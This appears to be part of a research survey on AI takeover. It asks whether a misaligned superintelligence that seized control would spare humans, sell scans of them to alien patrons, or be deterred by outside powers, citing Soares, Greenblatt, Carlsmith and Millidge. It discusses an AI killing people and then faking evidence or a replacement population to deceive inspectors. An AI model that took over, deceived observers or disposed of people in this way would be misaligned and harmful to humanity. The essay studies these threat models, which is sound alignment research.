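A signal can separate trustworthy agents from untrustworthy ones only if the untrustworthy ones won't copy it. If sparing humans takes a billionth of an AI's resources, any AI that expects to gain more than that by looking trustworthy will do it, including one that plans to break every agreement it signs. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* recognizes this problem, and compares the AI to a philanthropist who spends a tiny part of a fortune on a good reputation. It suggests that an AI could send a clearer signal by being much more generous to its makers. But the hedge would then take far more of the AI's resources.

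Observers would learn little about an AI from the fact that it spared its makers, but they would learn something if it refused to give up even a billionth of its resources to do so. It must have been in a great hurry or have thought that nobody's opinion would ever matter to it, and neither is attractive in a treaty partner. So the AI could have reason to do the minimum needed to spare humans, to avoid looking unusually bad, even if sparing them doesn't make it look good.

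The way an AI treats the weak may not predict how it will treat its equals. People sign contracts with meat-eaters, for example, without fearing for their own safety. An AI might kill humans because they can't retaliate, yet keep its promises to powers that can. Observers who understood this would learn little about the AI's reliability from how it treated its makers. Mostly, only those who cared about makers for other reasons would hold that treatment against it.

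### Checking how the humans are treated

Even observers who care have to find out what happened. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* quotes a friend's worry that people might be "nerve-stapled to smile for the cameras", meaning physically altered to seem content. If checking is hard and faking is easy, the AI could kill everyone and fabricate the evidence. Other AIs would expect this and might not bother to ask, and then the AI would have no reason to treat humans well. The post has no strong answer, but it suggests that an AI that had looked after its makers would want to prove it, so it might invite inspectors or keep durable records.

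The distances described earlier would hinder inspectors. *What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that powers meeting at a frontier may be able to enforce only the commitments they can verify there, because they can't see deep into each other's territory. An AI that had killed everyone but kept genetic data and archives could grow a new population near the frontier and present it as the survivors.

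Chakrabarti thinks aliens might be able to tell original survivors from replacements, because they may have picked up the radio signals that humans have been sending for decades. The AI could not alter signals sent before its takeover, because they travel at light speed and it could never catch up with them. A patron with a good enough receiver would know from these signals that humans had existed and something of how they lived, but not what the AI did to them afterward.

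How the AI treats people would also depend on what observers reward. A commenter on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* worries that arguments of this kind replace a risk of extinction with a risk of prolonged suffering, because they give the AI a reason to keep people alive but not to make their lives worth living. If a visitor can count people but can't tell whether they are happy, the AI has little incentive to do more than maintain their number.

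### Reading each other's minds

Advanced AIs may have better ways to establish trust. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that they could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI to represent both. An AI that could do this would not need its treatment of humans as evidence of its character. If it inspected the other AI's mind and found that the other AI did not care how makers are treated, it could dispose of its own makers.

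*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* replies that inspection is dangerous. An AI that lets a stranger inspect its mind reveals its capabilities, goals and exploitable weaknesses, and a more advanced stranger might show it a fake mind in return. Living humans are evidence that both sides can examine without exposing themselves. This reply is weaker if both sides have reached the limits of technology, as *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* expects, because neither would have reason to fear a far more capable deceiver. The reply also assumes that preserving humans takes enough resources to be convincing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that preservation is a hedge requiring few resources.

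But the timing is a better defense of the hedge than the post's own reply. The AI has to decide what to do with humans soon after the takeover, perhaps a billion years before it can inspect another mind, so it can't yet know whether that mind will be indifferent to makers or outraged on their behalf.

Inspection could even help humans at that point. If a visitor can read the AI's memory, the AI would find it much harder to hide a faked population or a history of abuse. An AI that expects to be inspected one day has more reason to actually treat people well, provided it thinks the visitor might care.

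### Observers who reward ruthlessness

Some observers might prefer an AI that killed its makers. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* mentions simulators who select the most ruthless agents, and a similar worry applies to contact with real civilizations. An alien AI that exterminated its own makers might see an AI that preserved its humans as sentimental, or wonder what else it would protect even if doing so harmed its neighbors.

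The post's answer is again that killing is irreversible, so an AI that is unsure what observers want should wait. That is reasonable while the AI remains unsure. If it meets a power that dislikes the arrangement, it can kill its humans then, and if it becomes confident that nobody is coming, it no longer needs them as a hedge. The post therefore describes this as a "conditional and temporary reprieve" for humanity.

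## The sceptical view: outside help would be rare and might buy only copies or captives

Soares grants that an AI might scan people's brains before killing everyone, in case it later met aliens who would trade for the records. Kind aliens might then give the restored people a small place to live. He hopes humans would do the same for others. If humanity built a safe AI and spread through space, it could offer a star to each misaligned AI it met in return for a copy of that AI's makers. He thinks trading the scans to neighboring aliens is a better hope than simulations or deals with distant civilizations.

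But Soares, whose username is So8res, doubts that such a sale is likely. In a reply to Greenblatt's notes, he questioned any estimate above 50% because the outcome seemed to him specific and narrow. The AI has to make the records, keep them intact until contact, find someone who wants them and agree on a price, and then the buyer has to treat the people well. If each step were 80% likely and independent of the others, all five would happen only about a third of the time. Greenblatt's estimates cover several kinds of deal, so the two men are not disputing exactly the same number.

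Soares allows that humans might get something. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he mentions a small future on an asteroid turned into a computer, in an alien zoo, or even around a star, and says he has not tried hard to work out which is most likely. Even humans who got a star would lose nearly all of the future humanity could have had.

### Competing uses of a patron's resources

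A patron has to offer the AI something it wants. Soares usually imagines an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, so the patron would have to give up matter it could use for its own purposes so that the AI could have more paperclips. He asks why anyone would do this for humans rather than for "giant gold obelisks", which stand for the countless other things a mind could want. Soares was writing about simulators and distant civilizations that the AI would never meet, but a patron at the frontier also has other uses for its galaxies.

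Suppose a patron owns a billion galaxies, sets aside a thousandth of them for minor causes, and divides that share equally among a million causes, so that each gets one galaxy. In the earlier example, a perfectly patient AI needed an offer of at least 20 galaxies to make keeping people alive worthwhile, so this patron could not save them. It could still persuade the AI to store records of them. If storage takes a trillionth of the AI's resources, the AI would break even at a fiftieth of a galaxy. A patron with many interests might therefore offer enough to buy copies of people but not enough to keep the originals alive.

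The obelisk example is also less convincing because a patron that likes obelisks can build them at home, whereas only Earth's AI has these humans. A patron that simply wants happy beings to exist can raise them in its own territory without giving any galaxies to a stranger. Soares makes a similar point about distant benefactors, who would do most of their good wherever it took the fewest resources. But a patron that cares about people who already exist, or is curious about this planet's history, can get what it wants only from Earth's AI.

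A patron also doesn't have to choose a single favorite, just as human societies pay for both monuments and hospitals. Soares's example shows that faint goodwill may not lead to a purchase, but we can't estimate from it how often goodwill would, because that depends on how strongly other minds care about particular strangers.

### Why the AI might prefer to sell records

A commenter on the Redwood Research notes argues that even if trade gave the AI a reason to preserve humanity, it probably would not spare people from something like death. The commenter would put the chance that it does below 1% if not for doubts about their own reasoning. The AI has to decide what to keep early on, before it knows whether aliens exist, who they are, or what they would offer. A record of the people would satisfy almost any trading partner. One who wants living humans could run the record as software or rebuild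 the people, and even the solar system around them. The AI would lose only the partners who insist that the original people must have lived on without interruption, which the commenter considers an oddly specific thing to care about.

Records would also attract more bidders. The commenter imagines altruists competing with "Weird Curious Zookeepers", who find humans interesting but don't especially want to help them. If an altruist is willing to offer up to 1,000 galaxies and nobody else is interested, it can negotiate a deal for far fewer. If a zookeeper would offer 300, the altruist has to offer more than that.

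The long wait before contact also gives the AI a reason to keep records rather than living people, because a well-kept record would stay the same while a living population might change until it had little in common with people today. The AI could also put a copy on every ship, ready to sell wherever it met a buyer.

Greenblatt replies that the highest bidder would be unlikely to want something nearly as bad for humans as death, because he expects much of the effort to keep humans alive to come from a wish to satisfy humans' own preferences. He asks about buyers who want the AI not to do anything that humans consider as bad as death. The commenter answers that aliens could care about so many things that their wishes are unlikely to match those of people alive today. Even well-meaning bidders might want to give humans a fairly nice zoo that also served some other purpose.

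Greenblatt's point about the highest bidder works best for something that only one buyer can have. An AI that sells a record still has it, and can sell one copy to an altruist, another to a zookeeper, and a third to a scientist who wants experimental subjects. To prevent this, the altruist would have to pay more for exclusive rights than all the other buyers combined. It would also have to trust the AI to erase every remaining copy, including any hundreds of millions of light-years away.

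However, the AI could scan everyone and also keep them alive, which would let it serve both buyers who want records and buyers who want living people. If Greenblatt is right about the delays, an AI that was going to scan the whole population anyway would give up little more by sheltering it.

The AI might scan only a few thousand people, which could be enough to satisfy a collector or a scientist. It could gather them quickly and let everyone else die. Sparing the rest would then take the full billionth of its resources, and only civilizations that wanted people's lives to continue uninterrupted would compensate it for that. The earlier example assumed that one civilization in ten would care about human survival. If only one in a thousand wants uninterrupted lives, the offer needed to keep everyone alive rises from 20 galaxies to 2,000.

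### The alien zoo

A buyer that runs the records or rebuilds the people might keep them in an alien zoo, physical or simulated, for its own purposes. They might be comfortable, but they would have no say in where they lived or what the buyer did with them.

One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* objects that a zoo is much the same as the AI taking the rest of the universe and leaving humans alone. The commenter says Soares starts by arguing that the AI would kill everyone and ends by arguing that survival would be bad too. Soares replies that he was answering people who want to know why an AI wouldn't just ignore them, trade with them or care about them, and that people who ask why an AI would kill them are not thinking about alien zoos.

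He also expects that a mind with some liking for humans would change them. He suggests that humans trying to preserve nature might alter it deeply to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own taste. An AI or an alien that treated humanity this way would end up with an improved imitation. In the comments on Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025), he says the result might be to humans what dogs are to wolves. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes asks whether a buyer would need real humans at all, since a plush toy can satisfy someone who wants a pet.

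How much a keeper changed its humans would presumably depend on why it wanted them. A keeper studying history would have reason to leave them as they were, because altered humans would be poor evidence of what happened on Earth. One that wanted pets would have reason to breed them for tameness. The AI handing over the humans would have no reason to prefer the keeper studying history unless that keeper offered more.

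Even a keeper that sincerely wanted to respect human wishes might do it badly. The commenter who expects the AI to favor records suspects that advanced aliens would see human agency more as people see the agency of trees than that of dogs. They might be kinder to humans than people are to trees, but they would decide what was good for humans while hardly noticing human opinions. Greenblatt is more hopeful because he thinks respect for the actual preferences of existing intelligent beings is a fairly natural kind of caring, and he points out that humans have some of it.

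### Whether a restored copy has survived

Suppose the AI destroys a woman's brain while scanning it, stores the scan for a billion years and sells it to aliens, who run it in a simulated town. Whether she has survived depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

If a person is a living body, and lasts only as long as that body does, she died during the scan. The person who wakes up in the town has her memories and believes she is the same woman, but she is someone new. Neither the length of the wait nor the quality of the town changes this. This is even clearer if the scan does no harm, because the woman then lives out her life on Earth, whatever happens to the record. To save her, the AI would have to preserve her body, or at least her brain, perhaps by freezing it and reviving it later. Some who hold this view might say that a long freeze also breaks the continuity.

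If a person is instead a psychological pattern, she survives as long as someone later has her memories, character and intentions because of the record. A billion years in storage is then no worse than a night of dreamless sleep, except that the world she knew is gone when she wakes.

Soares thinks the ordinary concept of death stops working well in such cases. In his reply as So8res, he asks what to say if the AI sells copies of someone several times, or if the aliens distort the person's mind before restoring it. These are harder problems for the pattern view than the long wait. If ten buyers run the record, ten people wake up with an equal claim to be the woman, but they can't all be one person, because their lives differ from the first minute. It seems more sensible to say that she has ten continuations than that she is none of them, because otherwise her survival in one town would depend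 on whether a stranger in another galaxy had switched on a second copy. On that view, she has reason before the scan to care what happens to all ten, since one might live in comfort while the other nine spend their lives in a laboratory.

Distortion is a matter of degree. A restored woman who no longer minds confinement may still be the same person, but enough further changes would leave only someone who resembled her. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt counts people as dead if the AI makes them extremely different without their informed consent, for example by rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI.

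Another commenter says that people whom the AI stores as records and never runs are effectively dead, because the chance of meeting an alien AI that cares about humans is tiny. Greenblatt agrees that a record nobody ever runs counts as a death. But he expects the AI to run a few uploads if it had any motive at all, because doing so would take so few resources.

If the pattern view is right, a buyer could rescue a person, but that person could also survive into something worse than death. Another commenter on the notes would bet that a significant share of people would find being uploaded and traded to an alien zoo more frightening than dying, including many religious people who expect their souls to live on. People who think they end with their bodies have less to fear for themselves, though they might still object to what a buyer did to the copies.

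Whether aliens would buy more than copies also depends on what they value. One reader of Soares's argument pointed out that aliens who valued bodily continuity would have a reason to pay the AI to keep people physically alive. If most aliens think of persons as patterns, few will pay extra to preserve their bodies.

### Whether warnings should mention the possibility

Soares has often said that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, and some people who share his concern about AI think he should mention that it might not. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a critic argued that if death is not nearly certain, predicting it is deceptive rhetoric that could frighten people who care more about their families than about distant galaxies. The critic compared this to climate activists falsely saying that a missed emissions target would soon kill all of humanity. The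 critic added that because Soares himself cares more about the long-run future, he should be especially careful to check a claim that happens to win people over.

Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He observed that most people profess belief in some kind of afterlife, yet warn their friends of lethal dangers without adding that death may not be the end. He thinks the possibility of restoration by aliens can likewise go unmentioned. He accepted that saying "humanity will die" would be wrong if he meant that humanity would live on, confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thinks that outcome is unlikely.

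The argument resumed in 2025, when Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page of the book's online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, compares the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend's life but leave them paralyzed from the neck down, yet nobody would mention that in the warning. The page says that the title does not express complete certainty, and that unlikely scenarios should not distract from the most likely one, in which the AI uses up the Earth and wipes out humanity.

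In the discussion of Raemon's post, which defends the title, Soares said he left out the exception because he considers survival less likely than Greenblatt does and counts more outcomes as death, including the sale of digital backups to aliens. He expects most people would be confused and frustrated to be told that everyone would die "except maybe backups of us will be sold to aliens". He also thinks most of the less exotic possibilities involve something the public would call death.

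Greenblatt answered that the definition makes little difference. He is willing to call uploading without consent a death, but he expects some people to stay alive in the ordinary sense in most cases where AIs take over. He objects to the stronger claim because he thinks making incorrect or weak arguments is bad, and he says the book's supplement does not deal seriously with how little the AI would give up by sparing people. Raemon defends the title but accepts that it is fine to disagree with its literal wording on the grounds that the AI might be slightly nice and sparing people would take very little.

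Soares's defense is persuasive when people survive only as stored records. A warning that someone will die can honestly omit the possibility that an unknown buyer restores them in a billion years, especially when many listeners would not accept the copy as themselves. But the defense doesn't justify omitting the chance that ordinary people go on living on Earth or in shelters. Anyone who thinks that chance is large would mislead people by saying that everyone dies. Soares thinks it is small, so he and Greenblatt disagree here about what would happen, not how to describe it.

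### Why rescue is no substitute for prevention

The two sides agree on many of the implications. Greenblatt asked Soares whether he had ever seen anyone prominent cite trade with aliens, with or without contact, as a reason for optimism. Soares said he had so often heard people cite trade without contact to argue that AI wouldn't kill everyone that he assumed they found it a substantial reason for hope. He withdrew that assumption about Greenblatt, who considers such trade a substantial reason to think literal extinction is less likely but mainly cares about the long-run future. Greenblatt would not call full control by misaligned AIs a good outcome even if 80% of humans survived the violence.

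A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* goes further and describes reliance on helpful aliens as a way of giving up. What people do now may greatly affect whether an AI takes over, but it hardly affects whether there is a kind buyer at the frontier. Someone who mainly wants humans to keep control of their future has almost as much reason to prevent a takeover if they put the chance of rescue at 75% as if they put it at 5%.

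## Whether the powers met at the frontier would care about humans

Any civilization that reaches the frontier has probably built advanced AI of its own. Any interest in humans would come from the civilization itself or from its AI, depending largely on which was in control.

### Four kinds of outside power

Evolved beings may still be in charge of the powers met at the frontier. Evolution shaped them as it shaped people, so they are the most likely to feel something like pity, and perhaps to want humans as pets or curiosities. But they could hardly hold a frontier without powerful AI. Soares gives odds of four to one that aliens or an alien AI would eventually overpower humans if humans somehow never built a superintelligence, and other species without one would presumably do no better.

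The outside power may instead be an AI that is faithful to its makers. It would care about humans roughly as much as its makers do, so it could help them generously or be indifferent to them. Makers who had narrowly avoided an AI takeover might sympathize with a species that hadn't.

An alien AI that had subjugated its own makers would have a reason not to intervene on behalf of humans. If it agreed that makers deserve protection, its neighbors could challenge its treatment of its own. It might still buy humans to study, and if it had kept its makers alive out of mild sympathy, it might feel the same way about humans.

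It is harder to guess what an AI would want if its makers are gone. If it killed them because they were in the way, it probably has no use for humans except as specimens. If they died out for some other reason, or chose to, the AI may still be carrying out their wishes, and so could be as kind as they were.

### Whether expansion selects against kindness

Earth's AI would meet only powers that expanded, and these may not be representative of the minds that exist. A gentle species that stays at home, for example, would never reach a frontier.

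Misaligned AIs could be more common at the frontier than elsewhere, because some species that keep control of their AI may not expand far. Soares guesses that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. Suppose the other two-thirds keep control, but half of them settle only a few stars, while every misaligned AI expands. Then half the powers at the frontier are misaligned AIs. A species with strong scruples about how it treats strangers might be especially likely to stay home, for example because it doesn't want to settle planets where life could still evolve.

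On the other hand, kindness is a reason to expand. Soares argues that a wide range of goals favor expansion because more resources help with nearly all of them, and a civilization that wants to help strangers can help more of them if it owns a billion galaxies. Mild kindness would also hardly slow its expansion if Greenblatt is right that sparing a planet's natives takes only about a billionth of a power's resources. A loss that small would matter only if the competition were extremely close.

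Kindness may even help a civilization grow. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written essays on sharing the world with AIs whose values differ from ours, points out that tolerant societies attract people and waste less on conflict. He thinks this helps explain why so many European scientists, including Germans, worked on the American atomic bomb rather than for the Nazis. Soares expects that if humans expand without superintelligence, the worst societies will spread less, because suppressing debate and moral progress also tends to cripple science.

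These advantages might not last. An AI that designs its own workers doesn't need to attract immigrants, and it can suppress dissent without losing its scientists. So the benefits of tolerance give us reason to expect some kindness from evolved species and the AIs faithful to them, but little reason to expect it from misaligned AIs.

Expansion probably selects strongly against scruples that would keep a civilization at home. But a patron needs only the kind of concern that would lead it to devote a few galaxies to humans, and expansion probably selects very weakly against that.

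### How good an alien-run universe would be

In 2022 Soares, writing with Rob Bensinger, estimated how well the future would go if different kinds of minds controlled the part of the universe that humans could otherwise reach. He sorted the outcomes into seven categories and stressed that his numbers were off the cuff.

He gave odds for humans who never build superintelligence and are never conquered. He also gave odds for a mixture in which such humans keep control 20% of the time, aliens take over 50%, and a misaligned AI built by aliens takes over 30%. Subtracting the humans' share from the odds for the mixture gives his implied estimate for the outside powers.

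| Outcome | Meaning | Humans left alone | Aliens or their misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the value the future could have | 14% | Under 1% |
| Weak utopia | At least as good as a universe full of greatly improved human civilizations | 68% | 2% |
| Pretty good | At least as good as a universe full of fairly happy people of 2022 | 3% | 26% |
| Conscious "meh" | No worse than an empty universe, with a lot of experience in it | 7% | 17% |
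| Unconscious "meh" | No worse than an empty universe, with little or no experience in it | 7% | 51% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | About 0 | About 0 |

Soares expects misaligned AIs to leave a universe with almost nobody in it. If these AIs account for 30 percentage points of the mixture, nearly all of them in the unconscious "meh" category, then aliens who keep control would produce a pretty good universe or better a little under half the time.

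That is fairly optimistic about aliens, but a civilization could fill its galaxies with happy lives and still refuse to give one of those galaxies to humans. Soares is less optimistic about how aliens would treat humans. He thinks most would not be glad to find us. His tentative median guess is that many would trade grudgingly but kill us if we were weaker, and that a smaller share would be friendly. Subjugated humans would be very weak and have nothing to trade, so only the friendly aliens could be of use to them.

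He thinks humans came to care about strangers through an unusual combination of circumstances. Our ancestors depended on people outside their families, weren't clever enough to calculate what each kindness would gain them, and developed too quickly for natural selection to weaken their sympathies. Nobody knows how often this combination occurs elsewhere.

Soares also doubts that most aliens are conscious. He gives odds of only one to two or one to three that many advanced species are sentient, and a one-in-four chance that his thinking contains a huge mistake. He sees consciousness as an accident of human evolution that intelligence doesn't require. As an example, he imagines a time machine that tries random actions and resets the universe until it gets the result it was set to produce. Such a machine could achieve difficult things without being conscious.

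This leads him to rank the aliens humans might meet. He divides them into "brethren", whose strange goals humans would be glad to see fulfilled, and "squiggle maximizers", which turn galaxies into something worthless. He expects unconscious brethren to be the most common, followed by unconscious squiggle maximizers, conscious brethren and conscious squiggle maximizers. He expects both the best and the worst alien futures to come from conscious species, because they are far more likely to have goals that involve experience.

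One reader thought it more likely than not that many mammals have some inner experience. That would make consciousness less peculiar to humans, but it is weak evidence about aliens because mammals share ancestors and a basic brain structure. Another reader cut the odds of a good future for humans with aligned AI by about half, because competing groups might each use it shortsightedly and ruin things for everyone. The same could happen to aliens, so a species that aligned its AI might still have little kindness left by the time it reached the frontier.

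### If nearly everyone loses control

Controlling advanced AI may be so hard that almost every species fails to do it. Earth's AI would then mostly meet other AIs that had escaped their makers' control, which would weaken the argument that at least one of many possible buyers must be kind.

Suppose there are two possibilities, equally likely before anyone knows how things went on Earth. Either keeping control of AI is moderately hard and two-thirds of species manage it, or it is extremely hard and only one in a thousand do. Suppose also that one in five of the species that keep control would act as patrons, that no misaligned AI would, and that Earth's AI can deal with 20 outside powers.

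If the problem is moderately hard, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the 20 powers is a patron. If it is extremely hard, the chance is about 0.4%. Averaging the two gives 47%. If each power had the same average chance of being a patron, independently of the others, the figure would be 75%.

But the humans in this situation already know that Earth failed, and Earth was three times as likely to fail if the problem is extremely hard. This should raise their estimate of the chance of extreme difficulty to 75% and lower their chance of finding a patron to about 24%, since there would be fewer civilizations able to help.

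Even if very few species keep control of their AI, Earth's AI could still find a patron if it can deal with many more powers. If one species in a thousand keeps control, Earth's AI would need to deal with about 3,500 powers for an even chance that one is a patron. Greenblatt also allows for AIs that care a little about humans without being faithful to anyone. These could matter more than the rare species that keep control. If one misaligned AI in a hundred were like that, the chance of finding a patron among 20 powers in the extremely hard case would rise from 0.4% to nearly 20%.

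If humans lose control of their AI, that is evidence that other species do too, but its strength depends on why humans failed. If the main reason is carelessness, the evidence is weak. Soares thinks the problem is hard "but not that hard", and that many aliens may be smarter or better coordinated than humans. A hive-mind species, for instance, might not need to rush. Although Soares is pessimistic about humanity and doubtful about rescue, he guesses that most alien species keep control of their AI. He worries, however, that species resembling ours would also fail, and those might be the ones most inclined to sympathize with us.

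A commenter on the Redwood Research notes argues that if AIs had a decent chance of respecting the preferences of existing beings, the alignment problem would be 90% solved. By that reasoning, kind AIs would be common elsewhere mainly if they were easy to build, in which case humans would have been less likely to need a patron.

### Whether humans would rescue aliens

Humans are the only species anyone can question about this. In the comments on the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt asked a skeptic to suppose that humans had kept control and found aliens living on a planet that humans could turn into computers. The aliens don't want to be replaced. He asked whether humans would do anything to them as bad as killing them.

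One commenter doubts that they themselves would respect the preferences of arbitrary intelligent beings. They expect humans to care what aliens want, but perhaps to upload them anyway, because the same matter could then support vastly more aliens or humans. They also think humans probably wouldn't let the aliens have their own superintelligence, though this depends on how well attackers do against defenders. Alien patrons who reasoned this way might free people from Earth's AI, but then upload them without their consent and forbid them to build a superintelligence.

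Another commenter gives a harder case, a planet of conscious beings who have not yet built superintelligence. They have many desires, and their children could enjoy some alien kind of fun if brought up differently. But most of them believe that the best possible future is to build a machine that turns everything into paperclips, including themselves and their children. They would object strongly to being stopped. Paperclips elsewhere would not console them, just as humans wouldn't agree to die in exchange for a utopia elsewhere. The commenter predicts that a significant faction of humans would demand violent intervention.

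One respondent doubts that evolution would produce such a species and suggests looking at real cultures, such as the Aztecs or Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge. The objection is reasonable, since beings who wanted to die would leave few descendants, but the case still shows that respecting what a people wants can conflict with protecting its members. For example, someone who would leave the adults alone might still rescue the children.

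In most scenarios where an AI subjugates humans, a patron wouldn't face this conflict, because the humans would want help. The conflict would return if the AI had altered them to approve of its rule, since a patron that did what they asked would leave them under it.

Soares discusses a case closer to the human one. Humans share a border with ant-people who are about to wipe out the Fuzzies, a species that lives in the ant-people's territory and hasn't yet developed advanced technology. He thinks humans should bargain for the Fuzzies' rights rather than go to war, which would be wasteful, and should not care less about the Fuzzies just because the ant-people don't care about them at all. He expects people's concern for others to keep widening, as it has through recorded history.

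That is encouraging, but it is one man's view of what humans should do and his hope about what they will become. People's treatment of animals is less encouraging. A reader of Soares's estimates reckoned that farm animals, if they are conscious, go through about 100 billion years of experience in factory farms every year. Many people dislike factory farming but still buy its products. An alien species that behaved the same way might do nothing for humans even if many of its members pitied them.

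Greenblatt's hope that other minds would respect existing beings' wishes relies on the human example, and a critic objects that he is generalizing from one case. The objection is fair, but humans are better evidence about other evolved social species than about AIs. A commenter in the same discussion thinks this kind of concern arose because creatures with limited abilities had to model one another and deal with each other repeatedly, and doubts that current AI training produces it.

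### Existence, suffering and self-government

An outside power could care that humans exist, that they don't suffer, or that they govern themselves, and each concern would lead it to ask for different things.

A power that cares only that humans exist might be satisfied with a small colony or a stored record. Soares thinks people would find a universe with aliens in it richer, even if they had to share the territory, and aliens may feel the same about humans. But one reader points out that a civilization that wants alien company can simulate evolution until it produces aliens and choose the most agreeable ones, so it might not need humans.

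Concern about suffering is more useful to captives whom the AI is mistreating, but a power that wanted only to end human suffering could offer the AI something in return for killing everyone painlessly or removing their capacity for distress. If it also wanted as much happiness as possible, it might do the same for a different reason. Carlsmith notes that a strict utilitarian with enough power would replace human bodies with whatever arrangement of matter produced pleasure most efficiently.

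An outside power that isn't conscious might not see why suffering matters. Another reader of Soares's estimates observes that a small difference in how a being processes information determines whether people treat it as priceless or like a houseplant, and that this would look absurd to an alien without consciousness. The reader considers this favorable for trade, because such an alien might agree to change how its own computers run to support joyful lives, since the change would matter so little to it. By the same reasoning, it might readily insist on decent treatment for humans, but only if someone who did care asked it to.

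Concern for self-government would protect humans best. Carlsmith describes a kind of niceness that gives weight to what other beings want, even when their goals seem pointless. He thinks a person who woke up in a civilization of peaceful aliens who spent everything they had on paperclips should probably leave them mostly alone, however much better that person could use the resources. He is also open to showing such respect to sophisticated beings that aren't conscious. He points out that aliens might have their own idea of consciousness and decide that humans don't meet it.

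Respect for boundaries could also discourage a rescue, because the humans live inside the AI's territory. Carlsmith accepts that some abuses justify crossing a boundary, often because the abuser is violating someone else's boundaries. For example, parents may not torture a child in their own living room, and a state's sovereignty doesn't entitle it to commit genocide. If Earth's AI were torturing people, a patron with these views would have a clear case for intervening.

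The case is less clear if the humans are comfortable but powerless. Carlsmith imagines a sect of law-abiding people who love paperclips and grow so rich through honest work that they control most of the future. He would consider losing the galaxies to them a catastrophe, but a different sort of wrong from killing people and taking what they have. Earth's AI did not acquire its power honestly, so even well-treated humans would have a grievance. But the takeover could have happened hundreds of millions of years before a patron arrived, and the patron would have to decide whether people who had never been free were still owed freedom.

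A protector would also have to understand what freedom means to humans. Soares worries that well-meaning aliens might give each person complete liberty and a supply of wishes, which many people would not survive.

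## Whether an outside power could force a change by war or deterrence

A patron that could not buy the humans' freedom might use or threaten force to win it. The few analyses of war between powers that hold whole galaxies mostly concern whether the far future would be peaceful. They don't cover captives, so their implications for subjugated humans have to be inferred.

### The case that defenders would win

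The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, argues that an attacker would need far more mass and energy to destroy a mature civilization than the defender would need to survive. He imagines two civilizations that have each settled a whole galaxy, reached the limits of technology and prepared for war. Their galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart, like the Milky Way and Andromeda, and nothing travels faster than light. Rob Wiblin presented the same analysis in a 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, so the two sources are not independent. Millidge says he is not a physicist and could be wrong about details.

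The attacker's most powerful weapon is a laser beam. Wiblin says that many stars' worth of lasers firing together could deliver 10^35 watts to a planet-sized target. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10^32 joules, which the beam could deliver in about a thousandth of a second. The target would get no warning, because the beam would arrive with the first light that could reveal it.

But the attacker sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. Ignoring gravity, a habitat that changes its speed by one meter per second could be about 160 billion kilometers from where the attacker expects it when the beam arrives. If the beam lights up a circle 300 kilometers in radius, the attacker would have nearly 300 million billion places to aim it.

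Projectiles avoid this problem because they can carry sensors and steer. They don't need explosives, because their speed gives them enough energy. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, calculates that one tonne moving at 99% of light speed carries as much energy as 131 billion tons of TNT, about twenty times the world's nuclear arsenal. But projectiles are slower than light, so a defender that spotted one leaving Andromeda at 90% of light speed would have nearly 280,000 years to prepare. The defender could use lasers to push it slightly off course, and the projectile would then almost certainly hit nothing.

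Beams and projectiles can only destroy, so an attacker that wants to take territory has to send ships that stop at their destination. Wiblin considers these ships the least promising weapon. They would be visible for thousands of years as they slowed down, and would then face a defender with all its industry nearby.

The defender can make itself harder to hit by spreading out. Wiblin describes a civilization that uses hydrogen from its stars to fuel billions of habitats, which keep changing course at random. It would watch the space around its galaxy for incoming objects and, if self-replicating machines got through, destroy them before they multiplied. It would also hide enough weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack.

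Millidge concludes that conquest would usually use up more than the conqueror gained. He makes exceptions for an attacker that hates the defender for ideological reasons and for a young defender that hasn't prepared. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill points out that castles and trenches favored defenders only until someone invented a way past them. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack once there is nothing left to invent, whoever gets to one first, which in Earth's case would be the AI, could keep it indefinitely.

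### Stopping a ship

A rocket slows down by throwing exhaust ahead of it. At the start it has to slow both the ship and all the fuel it will burn later, so the fuel it needs grows very quickly with speed.

Near light speed, ordinary speeds don't simply add up. Physicists use a quantity called rapidity, which does. A ship moving at speed v has a rapidity of half the natural logarithm of (1 + v/c)/(1 − v/c), where c is the speed of light. If its exhaust leaves at speed u, burning fuel until its mass falls from m₀ to m₁ changes its rapidity by u/c times the logarithm of m₀/m₁. The ship stops when the two are equal, which gives the relativistic rocket equation:

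m₀/m₁ = ((1 + v/c) / (1 − v/c))^(c/2u)

At 90% of light speed, the fraction in the large brackets is 1.9 divided by 0.1, or 19. A perfect engine would turn all its fuel into light and send it straight ahead, so its exhaust speed would be c and the mass ratio would be the square root of 19, about 4.4. If the exhaust leaves at a tenth of light speed, the ratio is 19 to the fifth power, about 2.5 million. A ship that weighs 1,000 tonnes when it stops would have to start braking at 4,400 tonnes with the perfect engine and 2.5 billion tonnes with the slower exhaust.

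| Speed before braking | Mass ratio with a perfect light engine | Mass ratio with exhaust at a tenth of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of light speed | 1.02 | 1.22 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 243 |
| 90% | 4.4 | 2.5 million |
| 99% | 14 | 310 billion |

These figures apply if lasers at home push the ship up to speed. If the ship also has to accelerate on its own fuel, the ratios are squared, so at 90% of light speed they become 19 and about 6 trillion.

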